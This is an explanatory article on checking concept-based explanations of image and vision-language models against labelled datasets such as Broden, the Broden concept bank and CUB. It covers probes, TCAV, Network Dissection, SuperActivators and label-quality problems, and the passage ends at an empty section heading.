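# Testing concept-based explanations of vision-language models against labelled concepts

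## Concepts, probes and vision-language models

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that describes what happens inside a neural network in terms of human concepts. A *concept* is a property that a person can name and point to in an image, such as a colour, a texture like "striped", a part like a wheel, or an object like a car. A network that processes images works on long lists of numbers, and concept-based methods search those numbers for concepts. They produce claims, for example that a certain direction among the numbers stands for "striped", or that a network classifies a picture as a zebra partly because of the stripes.

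Such claims are hard to check, but one way is to run the method on images that people have already labelled with concepts. A *concept suite* is a set of labelled images used for this check. Some suites contain photographs with a label on every pixel (Broden) or bird photographs with lists of attributes (CUB). Others contain computer-rendered scenes or pairs of images that differ in a single attribute.

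### Embeddings and two kinds of model

A *vision-language model* (VLM) relates images and text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes how most VLMs process an image. An image encoder cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, lists each patch's pixel values, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length. A transformer, a network in which every patch can use information from every other, then updates the vectors layer by layer. Each of these vectors is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an image, a patch or a word at some layer of a model. With 16-by-16 patches, an image 224 pixels square gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch embeddings at each layer.

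CLIP is the model for a family of VLMs that embed images and text but do not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of N pairs and compared every image with every text by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, one step involved over a billion pairings. Images and texts end up in a shared space, where a photograph of a zebra lies near the words "a photo of a zebra". CLIP can therefore classify an image among classes it never had as training labels, by embedding a short text for each class and picking the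 one closest to the image. Newer encoders keep this basic method. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, added captioning and the prediction of masked parts to the training, partly so that the encoder would supply better features to other VLMs.

Those other VLMs answer in text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built one of the first open ones, LLaVA, from CLIP's image encoder and an existing language model, Vicuna. A learned matrix converts each of CLIP's patch embeddings into a vector of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. Vicuna processes these *visual tokens* in one sequence with the words of the question and generates an answer word by word. CLIP's weights stayed fixed during training, so LLaVA can't use any information about the picture that CLIP's embeddings lack. Later systems also consist of an image encoder, a connector and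 a language model, but the connector is more elaborate. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with a SigLIP 2 encoder, in which a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one visual token. The tokens are therefore coarser than the encoder's features.

A vision-language model has no single "embedding of the image". Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, index the embeddings inside the language model by layer and by position in the sequence. They study the position at which the model produces a given word, such as "dog", because the embedding there combines information from the visual tokens. Someone who instead averaged over all patches in the image encoder could reach a different verdict on the same model and concept. A result on a concept suite is therefore about one layer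 and one position, or one way of pooling positions.

### Linear probes and concept vectors

The standard tool for reading a concept from embeddings is the *linear probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a kind of thermometer, an instrument that takes a reading at any layer and leaves the model as it was. The procedure is short. Run labelled images through the model and store the embedding z of each. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability that the concept is present as

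p = σ(v · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Fitting adjusts only the weight vector v and the number b, to make p high on images with the concept and low on images without it. The model's own weights do not change, which is why its embeddings are called "frozen". Researchers then measure how often the probe is right on images that were not used to fit it.

Probes use linear classifiers because a strong enough classifier could find stripes in the raw pixels, and its success would reveal nothing about the model. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file as hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but only the photograph would help a person who needs to escape the lion. Similarly, the layers of a network cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it into a form that a simple classifier can use.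 In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of a probe for the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. But when they tested an untrained network with random weights on handwritten digits, its layers also cut the probe's error, from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed partly because of information that was easy to read without training, so its score is more informative when compared with the score for an untrained network.

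The weight vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between "present" and "absent", so a step along v raises the probe's output more than a step of the same size in any other direction. This makes v a candidate for the direction that represents the concept, called a *concept vector*. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it a *concept activation vector* (CAV) and trained the classifier to distinguish examples of the concept from random images. For some concepts they needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.

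In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe for each of 148 object concepts, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. The embeddings had far more dimensions than there were images, and all 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. Performance on the training images is therefore not evidence of a probe's quality. The length of v isn't either, because on perfectly separable data an unconstrained logistic regression can keep improving its fit by increasing its weights without limit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scale every concept vector to length 1 and use only its direction.

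A simpler recipe does without a classifier. Average the embeddings of the images with the concept, average those of the images without it, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

If striped images average (3, 1) in a two-number embedding and other images average (1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0), so the second number is ignored. A detector can project a new embedding onto this vector and mark the concept as present if the result is past the midpoint between the two averages. Logistic regression instead fits the direction that best separates the two groups, which can differ from the difference of means when the numbers in an embedding vary together. The two methods mostly agreed in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50.

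CLIP can produce a concept vector without example images, because its text encoder maps the phrase "in a tree" directly to a vector in the image space. *Text2Concept*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, extends this to vision models trained without text, using a single learned linear layer to map their embeddings into CLIP's space.

A concept vector also gives a way to ask about the model's output. Kim and colleagues take an image x of class k, say a zebra, with embedding z at the chosen layer, and compute how the model's output for that class, h_k, changes when z moves a very small step along v:

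S(x) = ∇h_k(z) · v.

A positive S means that slightly more "striped" would push the output towards "zebra". The *TCAV score* (for testing with CAVs) is the share of images of the class for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.8. Because the score depends only on the sign of S, a concept can score 1.0 even if its influence on every image is tiny. Any set of images yields a vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer of the network GoogLeNet.

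### Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which examines a model after it has been trained, a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has its concepts built in. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those predictions alone, usually by a weighted sum, so one can see how much "has wings" contributed to "bird". Moayeri and colleagues built one for RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, using text-derived vectors for the dataset's 28 attributes. It classified 93.8% of images correctly, against 94.5% for a linear classifier that received the true attribute labels. But good class accuracy does not prove that the concept predictions are good, because the final layer can use any information in the concept scores that helps predict the class, even if it has nothing to do with the named concepts. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),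 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the underlying dilemma. A bottleneck with too few concepts loses accuracy, and variants that add unnamed dimensions recover the accuracy but let uninterpretable information through.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network, trained without concept labels, that approximates an embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes an activation for each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, and a decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their activations. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, so nearly all activations are zero for any one image. Parekh and colleagues used a similar method, a matrix factorisation with the same penalty on total activation, to split a model's embeddings for "dog" into 20 vectors; SAEs commonly have thousands of latents. Because training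 uses no labels, labelling mistakes can't affect the latents, but someone has to work out afterwards which concepts they represent. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or may have no effect on the model's output.

### The scores

Most results on concept suites come as one of six numbers. An image might have 576 patches (24 by 24), 100 of which are labelled "car". If a method marks 60 patches as "car" and 40 of those are among the labelled 100, it has marked 20 patches wrongly and missed 60.

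| Score | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all patches judged correctly | (40 + 456) / 576 = 0.86 |
| Precision | share of marked patches that are correct | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| Recall | share of labelled patches that the method marks | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.50 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | shared area divided by the area the two regions cover together | 40 / 120 = 0.33 |

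Accuracy is misleading here. Most patches contain no car, so a method that never marked anything would still score 0.83. The same problem occurs with whole images when a concept is rare, so many studies balance their test sets or report F1. For a single pair of regions, F1 and IoU always rank methods in the same order (F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)), but F1 is higher when the overlap is partial, so one paper's F1 can't be compared directly with another's IoU.

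The remaining number, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to methods that give a graded score rather than a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Suppose two images with stripes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.2. The striped image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The text-derived vectors of Moayeri and colleagues reached 0.8 on the attributes of RIVAL10. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare the concept is, so when a concept is very rare, most of the images that a detector with a high AUROC flags can still lack it.

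### Four questions about a concept

"The model has the concept of a car" can mean several things, and they call for different tests.

*Decodability* is how well a probe can predict a concept from an embedding. Labels on whole images are enough to measure it, using the probe's accuracy, F1 or AUROC on new images.

*Concept alignment* is the degree to which a vector or latent represents the intended concept rather than something that occurs with it. Cars often appear on roads, so a probe that has learned "road" will pass many tests for "car". To measure alignment, a test suite needs images that show cars without roads and roads without cars, and an ordinary collection of photographs may contain few of them.

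*Localization* is whether the method responds to the part of the image where the concept is. Each position in the image contributes to v · z, so one can map these contributions and compare the map with the labelled region by IoU. This comparison requires pixel labels, or at least bounding boxes. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues drew such maps for "building", the vectors often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a sign of open sky.

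*Reliance* is the degree to which the model's output depends on the concept. To establish it, one has to change something and observe the output; reading embeddings is not enough. Researchers studying language models encountered this problem early. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports a 2020 experiment with synthetic data in which a linguistic property was random noise, unrelated to the task, yet a probe could still decode it from the trained network well above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between all the information that can be decoded from a representation and the part that later computation uses. It notes a parallel in people, where category information is decodable across much of the visual system but only some of it predicts how people categorise what they see.

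In VLMs, the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can be very wide. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lies relative to another, then repeated the questions with a plain grey rectangle in place of the image. For left and right, a probe was correct 85% of the time, and the model's own accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the picture. For above and below, the probe was correct 94% of the time, but the model's accuracy was 59% with the picture and 60% with the grey rectangle. The model therefore made no use of the image for the distinction that was easier to decode. Liao and colleagues attribute the 94% to a default towards "above" that comes from language. That cannot fully explain it, because "below" was the right answer to 69% of these questions, and no constant default could score more than that. The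 embedding must contain something that varies from question to question, and the grey-rectangle test does not rule this out, since it shows only that the answers do not depend on the picture.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, call a VLM's wrong answer a *perceptual failure* when a linear probe cannot find the needed information in the model, and a *cognitive failure* when the probe can find it. Better image features might fix perceptual failures but would do little for cognitive failures.

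### What a label is true of

A label such as "striped: yes" describes an image, so no set of labelled images records what a model represents. A low score may therefore mean that the method missed a concept the model encodes, or that the model does not encode it, in which case finding nothing is the correct result. Theodoridis and colleagues add a further possibility. By "not encoded" they mean only "not linearly encoded", so the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. A high score is better evidence that a concept can be decoded from the model than that the model relies on it, because the labels are exactly what the probe has to predict but contain no information about what the model uses.

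A reference answer about what a model uses has to come from an experiment on that model. Kim and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they introduced the TCAV score. They wrote a caption into each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different share of wrong captions. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the caption would do badly. For cabs, all four networks depended mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, dependence on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. Even though the object and caption were known for every image, finding out which of them a network used took a separate test of that network.

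## Broden and other photographs labelled pixel by pixel

Tests of localization require labels on individual pixels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a large concept dataset with such labels, called Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), and used it to name individual units inside image classifiers. Researchers now use parts of Broden to test VLMs, and a cropped copy provides example images for concept vectors.

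### What Broden contains

Broden combines five older datasets. ADE supplies scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds more parts. OpenSurfaces supplies materials such as wood and fabric, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies textures such as "chequered".

| Category | Average images per class | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 |
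| Material | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | 854 | 234 |
| Object | 491 | 584 |
| Texture | 140 | 47 |
| Scene | 38 | 468 |

The labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels. A scene or texture label covers the whole image, so it can't be used to test localization. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier research into how people name colours. The colour labels describe pixels rather than objects, so a white wall in shadow may be labelled grey.

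Bau and colleagues merged the vocabularies of the five datasets so that each class corresponded to one English word. They joined synonyms, except for 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top". A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A drawback of merging by word is that a class such as "leg" can include legs that look nothing like each other.

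Finally, Bau and colleagues dropped every label with fewer than ten images, which left 1,197 classes. The categories in the table add up to 1,376, possibly because some words belong to more than one category. Ten images may be enough to check an existing detector, but they are very few for training a probe.

### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter, or *unit*, produces an *activation map*, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter responds strongly. Network Dissection scores each unit k as if its task were to outline a concept:

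1. Run every Broden image x through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by interpolating between neighbouring values. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T, and call the marked region M(x).
4. For each concept c, with labelled region L(x), add up the overlaps across the dataset and divide:

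   IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|.

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

The sums in step 4 include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. A picture from the texture dataset has no object labels, so it may show a car even though it has no "car" label. A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts that its units match, which Bau and colleagues call its *unique detectors*.

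Unlike a linear probe, this procedure involves no training, so a match can't come from a classifier that learned the concept from the labels. But it can only find concepts that match the activity of a single unit.

Suppose a concept covers 0.5% of the total area, the same as the unit's marked region. If the two were unrelated, their IoU would be about 0.0025, so the cut-off of 0.04 is sixteen times the score expected by chance. Even so, at a score of 0.04 only about 8% of the marked area lies on the concept. Large concepts limit the score further. If a concept covers 5% of the area, a unit whose marked region lies entirely within it can reach only 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. No unit can reach the cut-off for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area. The eleven colours are close to this limit, since they share all the pixels among them and so cover 9% each on average. These figures are approximate,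 because a unit may be more active in the images that count towards a particular category. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank.

Bau and colleagues also compared the names from Network Dissection with human judgement. Crowd workers looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of these regions. The test covered only units for which workers had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise places, workers accepted 71% of the names from Network Dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden's vocabulary, which has too few colour and texture concepts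 to describe most first-layer units well.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account, breaks the result down by category. In the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the object names but only 39% of the texture names. People described one unit in an earlier layer as a window detector, but its best match by overlap score was "chequered". Both descriptions are reasonable for a grid of panes, and the overlap score alone isn't enough to choose between them.

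One of the networks could be used to check Network Dissection, because part of the correct result was known in advance. The network had learned to colour black-and-white photographs and had never received a colour image as input, so it should have had few colour units. Network Dissection found almost none.

### The rotation experiment

Earlier work had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random mixtures of units. If that were true in general, it would make little sense to name units at all. Bau and colleagues tested it on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units. They replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256, using a random rotation Q, which leaves all distances and angles between embeddings unchanged. If f(x) is the layer's original output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is r = Qf(x), and

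g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)).

The rest of the network can therefore undo the rotation and give the same answers as before, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one for places and one for objects, and the number of units with names fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers on rotated and on unrotated input, and the resulting networks classified 51.7% and 51.9% of images correctly. Rotation therefore made almost no difference to how well the network could learn its task, which means that a network's accuracy doesn't show how many of its units have names.

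Some of the rotated mixtures looked convincing. For "head", the images that most strongly activated the best mixture seemed consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. The top few images alone would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to score a detector on every labelled image.

The experiment compares single units with random directions. It gives no evidence that single units match concepts better than concept vectors do, which are directions fitted to labelled examples.

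### Low overlaps and unmatched concepts

The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that the alignment between units and concepts is not random but finds the details weak. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Zhou and colleagues single out units for "bus" and "airplane" as especially good because they score above 0.25. Freiesleben also objects that the cut-off of 0.04 is very low and unexplained.

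His other objections concern coverage. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while some match many, such as "airplane" with up to 37. He adds that a unit can be active on airplanes without helping the network recognise them. In a follow-up experiment by the same group, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

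The scoring rule accounts for part of the low overlap. A unit allowed to mark only 0.5% of the area can't outline a large object, and a coarse activation map can't follow a fine contour. But "detector" is still too strong a word for a unit at the cut-off, because most of the area it marks may lie outside the concept. The three quarters of concepts with no matching unit are harder to interpret, because the network may represent some of them with several units together. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that tracks a human concept gets a low score if Broden has no label for that concept.

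Later methods have mostly kept Broden's masks but stopped linking each concept to a single unit. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, argue that one activation map is not enough to represent a concept, so they combine many maps with different weights. They get the weights from a small network, attached to an image classifier, that learns to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings. One of their measures is the share of a map's total activation that falls inside the Broden mask. On ResNet-50, CE-FAM scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect, which links concepts to single units, for objects (0.23 against 0.20) and parts (0.07 against 0.06), but lower for materials (0.15 against 0.17). Parts score low partly because they are small, so more of a map's activation tends to fall outside the mask.

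Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply Network Dissection to directions that they learned without labels. This works for any direction because projecting the embedding at each location onto the direction gives a map like a unit's activation map. They warn that limited annotations may bias the scores against methods that learn directions without labels, since these can find concepts that nobody labelled.

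### Broden masks and the patches of a VLM

The same idea applies to VLMs, which have an embedding for every image patch. Projecting each embedding onto a concept vector gives one score per patch, and a mask shows which patches should score high. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues used Broden this way in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (December 2025) to examine how a concept's scores spread over an image.

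Their main model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open VLM from Meta that answers questions about images. Their photographs were 4,503 images from the Pascal part of Broden, 3,578 from the OpenSurfaces part, and 5,000 from COCO, a separate dataset of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They chose the two Broden parts because their concepts don't necessarily fill the whole image. They also required at least 100 to 300 examples per concept, depending on the dataset, which was a much higher minimum than Bau and colleagues had set. This left 83 Pascal concepts, 26 OpenSurfaces materials and 29 COCO concepts.

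For each concept they trained a linear probe on patch embeddings (which they call token embeddings) and used its weights as the concept vector. The task was then to decide whether an image contained the concept anywhere, which requires one score per image. Goldberg and colleagues compared several ways to get it:

- take the highest score of any patch;
- average the scores of all patches;
- use the CLS token, an extra embedding that summarises the whole image, with its own concept vector;
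- use only the last patch, or a random one;
- skip the vectors and ask the model, "Is the concept of c present in the following?"

For every method that used vectors, they picked the layer and the threshold that gave each concept the best F1 on validation images. The table shows F1 on the test images, averaged over concepts with more weight for frequent ones.

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
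|---|---|---|---|
| Highest patch score | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Average of all patches | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CLS token | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Asking the model | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Last patch | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Random patch | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The highest patch score gave the best results on all three datasets, ahead of the next best method by 14 points on COCO, 6 on OpenSurfaces and 11 on Pascal, with an uncertainty of only one or two points. Materials were hard for every method. A random patch scored around 0.4, but F1 does not start from zero, because a threshold low enough to mark every image as positive still labels some of them correctly.

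The vector methods had labelled examples and a threshold tuned for each concept, while the model answered the question without either. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the model knows more about its images than it can put into words. The labels also follow conventions that the model could not learn from the question. If it correctly answers "yes" for a cup that the annotators left out, the answer is marked wrong. Comparing the highest score with the average is fairer, because both methods used the same patch embeddings and the same tuning.

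### Why most patches in a region look like background

The average does badly because most patches inside a labelled region have unremarkable scores. Goldberg and colleagues compared the scores of patches on a concept with the scores of patches from images without it. They left out background patches from images containing the concept, because a transformer mixes information between patches and the background could pick up some information about the concept.

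In early layers, the scores of patches on the concept overlap heavily with those of background patches. Deeper in the model, more of the concept patches score higher than 98% of background patches, but even in the best layers only about 40% do so on average. Patches just below this strict threshold may still carry some information, but no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Detection is possible because most images with the concept contain at least one patch with a very high score.

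Goldberg and colleagues explain this pattern by the way attention works. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer layer that lets each patch collect information from the others. They consider a simplified head that works along a single concept vector. If sᵢ is the concept score of patch i, the head changes it to

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is proportional to e^(γ sᵢ sⱼ).

The weights αᵢⱼ sum to 1 for each patch i. The number γ sets how strongly the scores influence attention, and λ sets how much the head adds. A patch with a high score attends mostly to other patches with high scores, so it receives a larger boost than the rest.

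Suppose an image has ten patches, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and let λ and γ both be 0.5. After one step the scores are 0.15, 1.29 and 2.48. The gap between the lower two values has grown by 14%, and the gap between the upper two by 20%. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap grows in this simplified setting, and that gaps near the top grow faster whenever the scores, weighted by attention, have a long upper tail. With very many steps the top patches would become equal in relative terms, but real models have too few layers for that to happen. A few patches therefore end up scoring well above the rest, and Goldberg and colleagues call these *SuperActivators*.

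The proof assumes that some patches are ahead from the start but does not explain why. Evidence from real models supports the rest of the account. Goldberg and colleagues found at least one head of the required kind for every concept in every model they examined, with a median of six. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, some of which involved text instead of images, removing these heads shrank the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middling ones more than removing random heads did. A simpler cause may also contribute. The mask for a car includes patches of bare door panel, which would be hard to recognise as part of a car on their own.

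Detection was best when the threshold let through only the top 5 to 10% of the scores on the concept. Lower thresholds caught more of the true patches but admitted too much background. Latents from sparse autoencoders, however, detected concepts about equally well over a wide range of thresholds, probably because their training already pushes most activations to zero.

Outlining a concept is harder than detecting it. Goldberg and colleagues tried nine standard methods for mapping which patches make an image's embeddings similar to a given vector, and compared the maps with the COCO masks. With the ordinary concept vector as the target, F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. In one kitchen photograph, the map for "person" spread over jars and pans. All nine methods had equal or better F1 when the target was the average of the image's own SuperActivators. That comparison included only images with at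 least one SuperActivator, so it leaves out the concepts that the detector missed.

### Mislabelled images in a cropped copy

Many studies that mention Broden use a *concept bank* of crops from its images instead of using its masks. The bank has a folder of positive and negative examples for each of 170 concepts. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou introduced it in 2022, and it comes with the code for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, a method for adding a bottleneck to an existing model.

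In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) audited this bank after their first experiments gave inconsistent results. They were developing a method for measuring how much a model relies on a concept, and wanted to know which concepts their encoder, SigLIP, represented poorly. They used SigLIP's text encoder to turn each concept's name into a vector, then tried to separate the positive images from the negative ones with that vector. When they looked at the images for the concepts with the worst results, they found that the labels were at fault, because many of the supposed positive examples did not show the concept.

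They dropped 27 of the 170 concepts, or 16%. The dropped concepts include small parts (eye, eyebrow, mouth, beak, knob), household objects (faucet, clock, jar, candlestick), four kinds of scene (bathroom, bedroom, dining room, street) and one texture, "blotchy". A probe trained on images with errors like these may learn whatever the mislabelled crops have in common, and a method that has found the real concept scores lower when tested on those images.

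Tokas and colleagues did not trace the errors found in the audit, which could have come from cropping the images or from the source datasets. The audit is therefore not evidence that the masks in the original Broden are wrong. Five of the 27 concepts (beak, cap, eye, eyebrow and mouth) are also among the Pascal concepts that Goldberg and colleagues tested. Goldberg and colleagues used Broden's own pixel labels rather than the crops, so the audit gives no reason to doubt their results.

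The other 143 concepts may also contain wrong labels. Tokas and colleagues inspected only the concepts that SigLIP separated worst, so a concept with a moderate share of wrong labels could have passed. They also give only examples, not an error rate for each concept. Anyone who reuses the bank would benefit from checking the images for every concept, which is feasible for 170 folders.

### What a mask adds to an image label

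Researchers can use a mask to check whether a vector for "car" scores as high on the road as on the car in the same photograph, without collecting pictures of cars away from roads. Masks also turn each photograph into hundreds of labelled patches for training a probe. The finding that a few patches carry most of the signal could not have been checked with image labels, because they don't show which patches should score high.

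Researchers can also use a mask to cover a concept and see how the model's output changes. Tokas and colleagues used this as their reference measure of how much a classifier relies on a concept. The COCO photographs they used had no masks for most Broden concepts, so they generated some with two other models, one that finds objects by name and one that outlines them. They tuned the first model on 1,000 photographs with boxes drawn by people, and at the best settings its boxes had an average IoU of 0.67 with the human ones. This test covered only concepts that share a name with one of COCO's 80 object classes, so the quality of the generated masks for other concepts is unknown.

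Masks are harder to interpret with transformers than they were in Network Dissection. A patch embedding contains information from the whole image, so a patch of road beside a car may carry some information about the car. If the vector for "car" scores high on that patch, the score counts as an error against the mask, even if the vector represents "car" correctly.

Masks also can't separate concepts that always occupy the same place. Almost every beak in a photograph is on a bird's head, and a single patch often covers both, so a vector for "bird's head" can score well as a detector of beaks. Other concepts have no region to mask. Tokas and colleagues give lighting and happiness as examples that their method can't handle.

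## Attribute datasets used for concept bottleneck models

To train a concept bottleneck model, researchers need images labelled with both a class and concepts. Most of them use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 bird photographs classified into 200 species, with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts.

### How CUB got its labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) chose the attributes in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB) with the help of an online tool for identifying birds. The 312 yes-or-no attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 possible colours. Only one crowd worker labelled the attributes of each photograph, but five marked the position of each of 15 body parts, and the dataset gives the median position. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its test photographs may overlap with the training images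 of networks trained on ImageNet or other pictures from Flickr.

The version that most bottleneck studies use comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They found the original labels noisy, because the workers were not bird experts and many attributes are similar. One worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous (reddish-brown). Koh and colleagues processed the labels in two steps:

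1. For each species and attribute, take a vote. If more than 50% of the crows have black wings according to the workers, label every crow as having black wings.
2. Keep only the attributes that are present in at least ten species after the vote.

This leaves 112 attributes, and all images of a species have identical labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't fit every image, since parts can be hidden and birds of one species can differ by sex and age. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses the same procedure but warns that the vote can make a model less fair.

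### A label that is false of the image

Male northern cardinals have red bellies and females have buff ones. Suppose CUB had 60 photographs of cardinals, 40 of males and 20 of females, and the workers labelled all of them correctly. The majority vote would label all 60 birds as having a red belly and not a buff one, so each female would have two wrong labels.

A model that judged every belly correctly would agree with the labels only on the 40 males, and would score 67% on both attributes. A model that ignored the belly, recognised the species and gave the standard answers for a cardinal would score 100%. The second model would therefore have higher concept accuracy, although its answers would be wrong for a third of the birds.

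*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of conflict occurs. The voted labels match the workers' original labels for only about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Among the 55% of pairs where the worker was most certain, the match rises only to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw the attribute but the vote removed it, as with the female cardinal's buff belly.

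Bottleneck models score about 95% on the voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting attributes from the species. This assumes that the workers were right, but the vote was meant to correct their mistakes. If a worker mistakes red for rufous, a model that predicts "red" may match the voted label but not the worker's. Saralajew and colleagues' own results are consistent with such mistakes. Their models trained on the workers' labels matched those labels on 80% of test pairs but matched the voted labels on 84%. Species cues could also produce this pattern, so the score that a perfectly accurate observer would get is unknown.

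### Other bottleneck datasets

CelebA has 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses", for each of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 85 attributes for each of 50 kinds of animal, not for each photograph, so every zebra photograph has the same labels. Derm7pt contains images of skin lesions and labels for a seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to detect melanoma.

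CheXpert contains chest x-rays with labels taken from medical notes. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses 13 of these labels as concepts, with 178,731 training examples. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, point out that some of the labels occur together. For example, x-rays of patients with lung lesions also tend to show support devices.

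Koh and colleagues also used 36,369 observations from knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Radiologists labelled each x-ray separately, so two knees with equally severe arthritis can have different concept labels. But some labels still depend on the diagnosis, because radiologists assessed most concepts only in patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero for everyone else.

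### Accuracy and corrections

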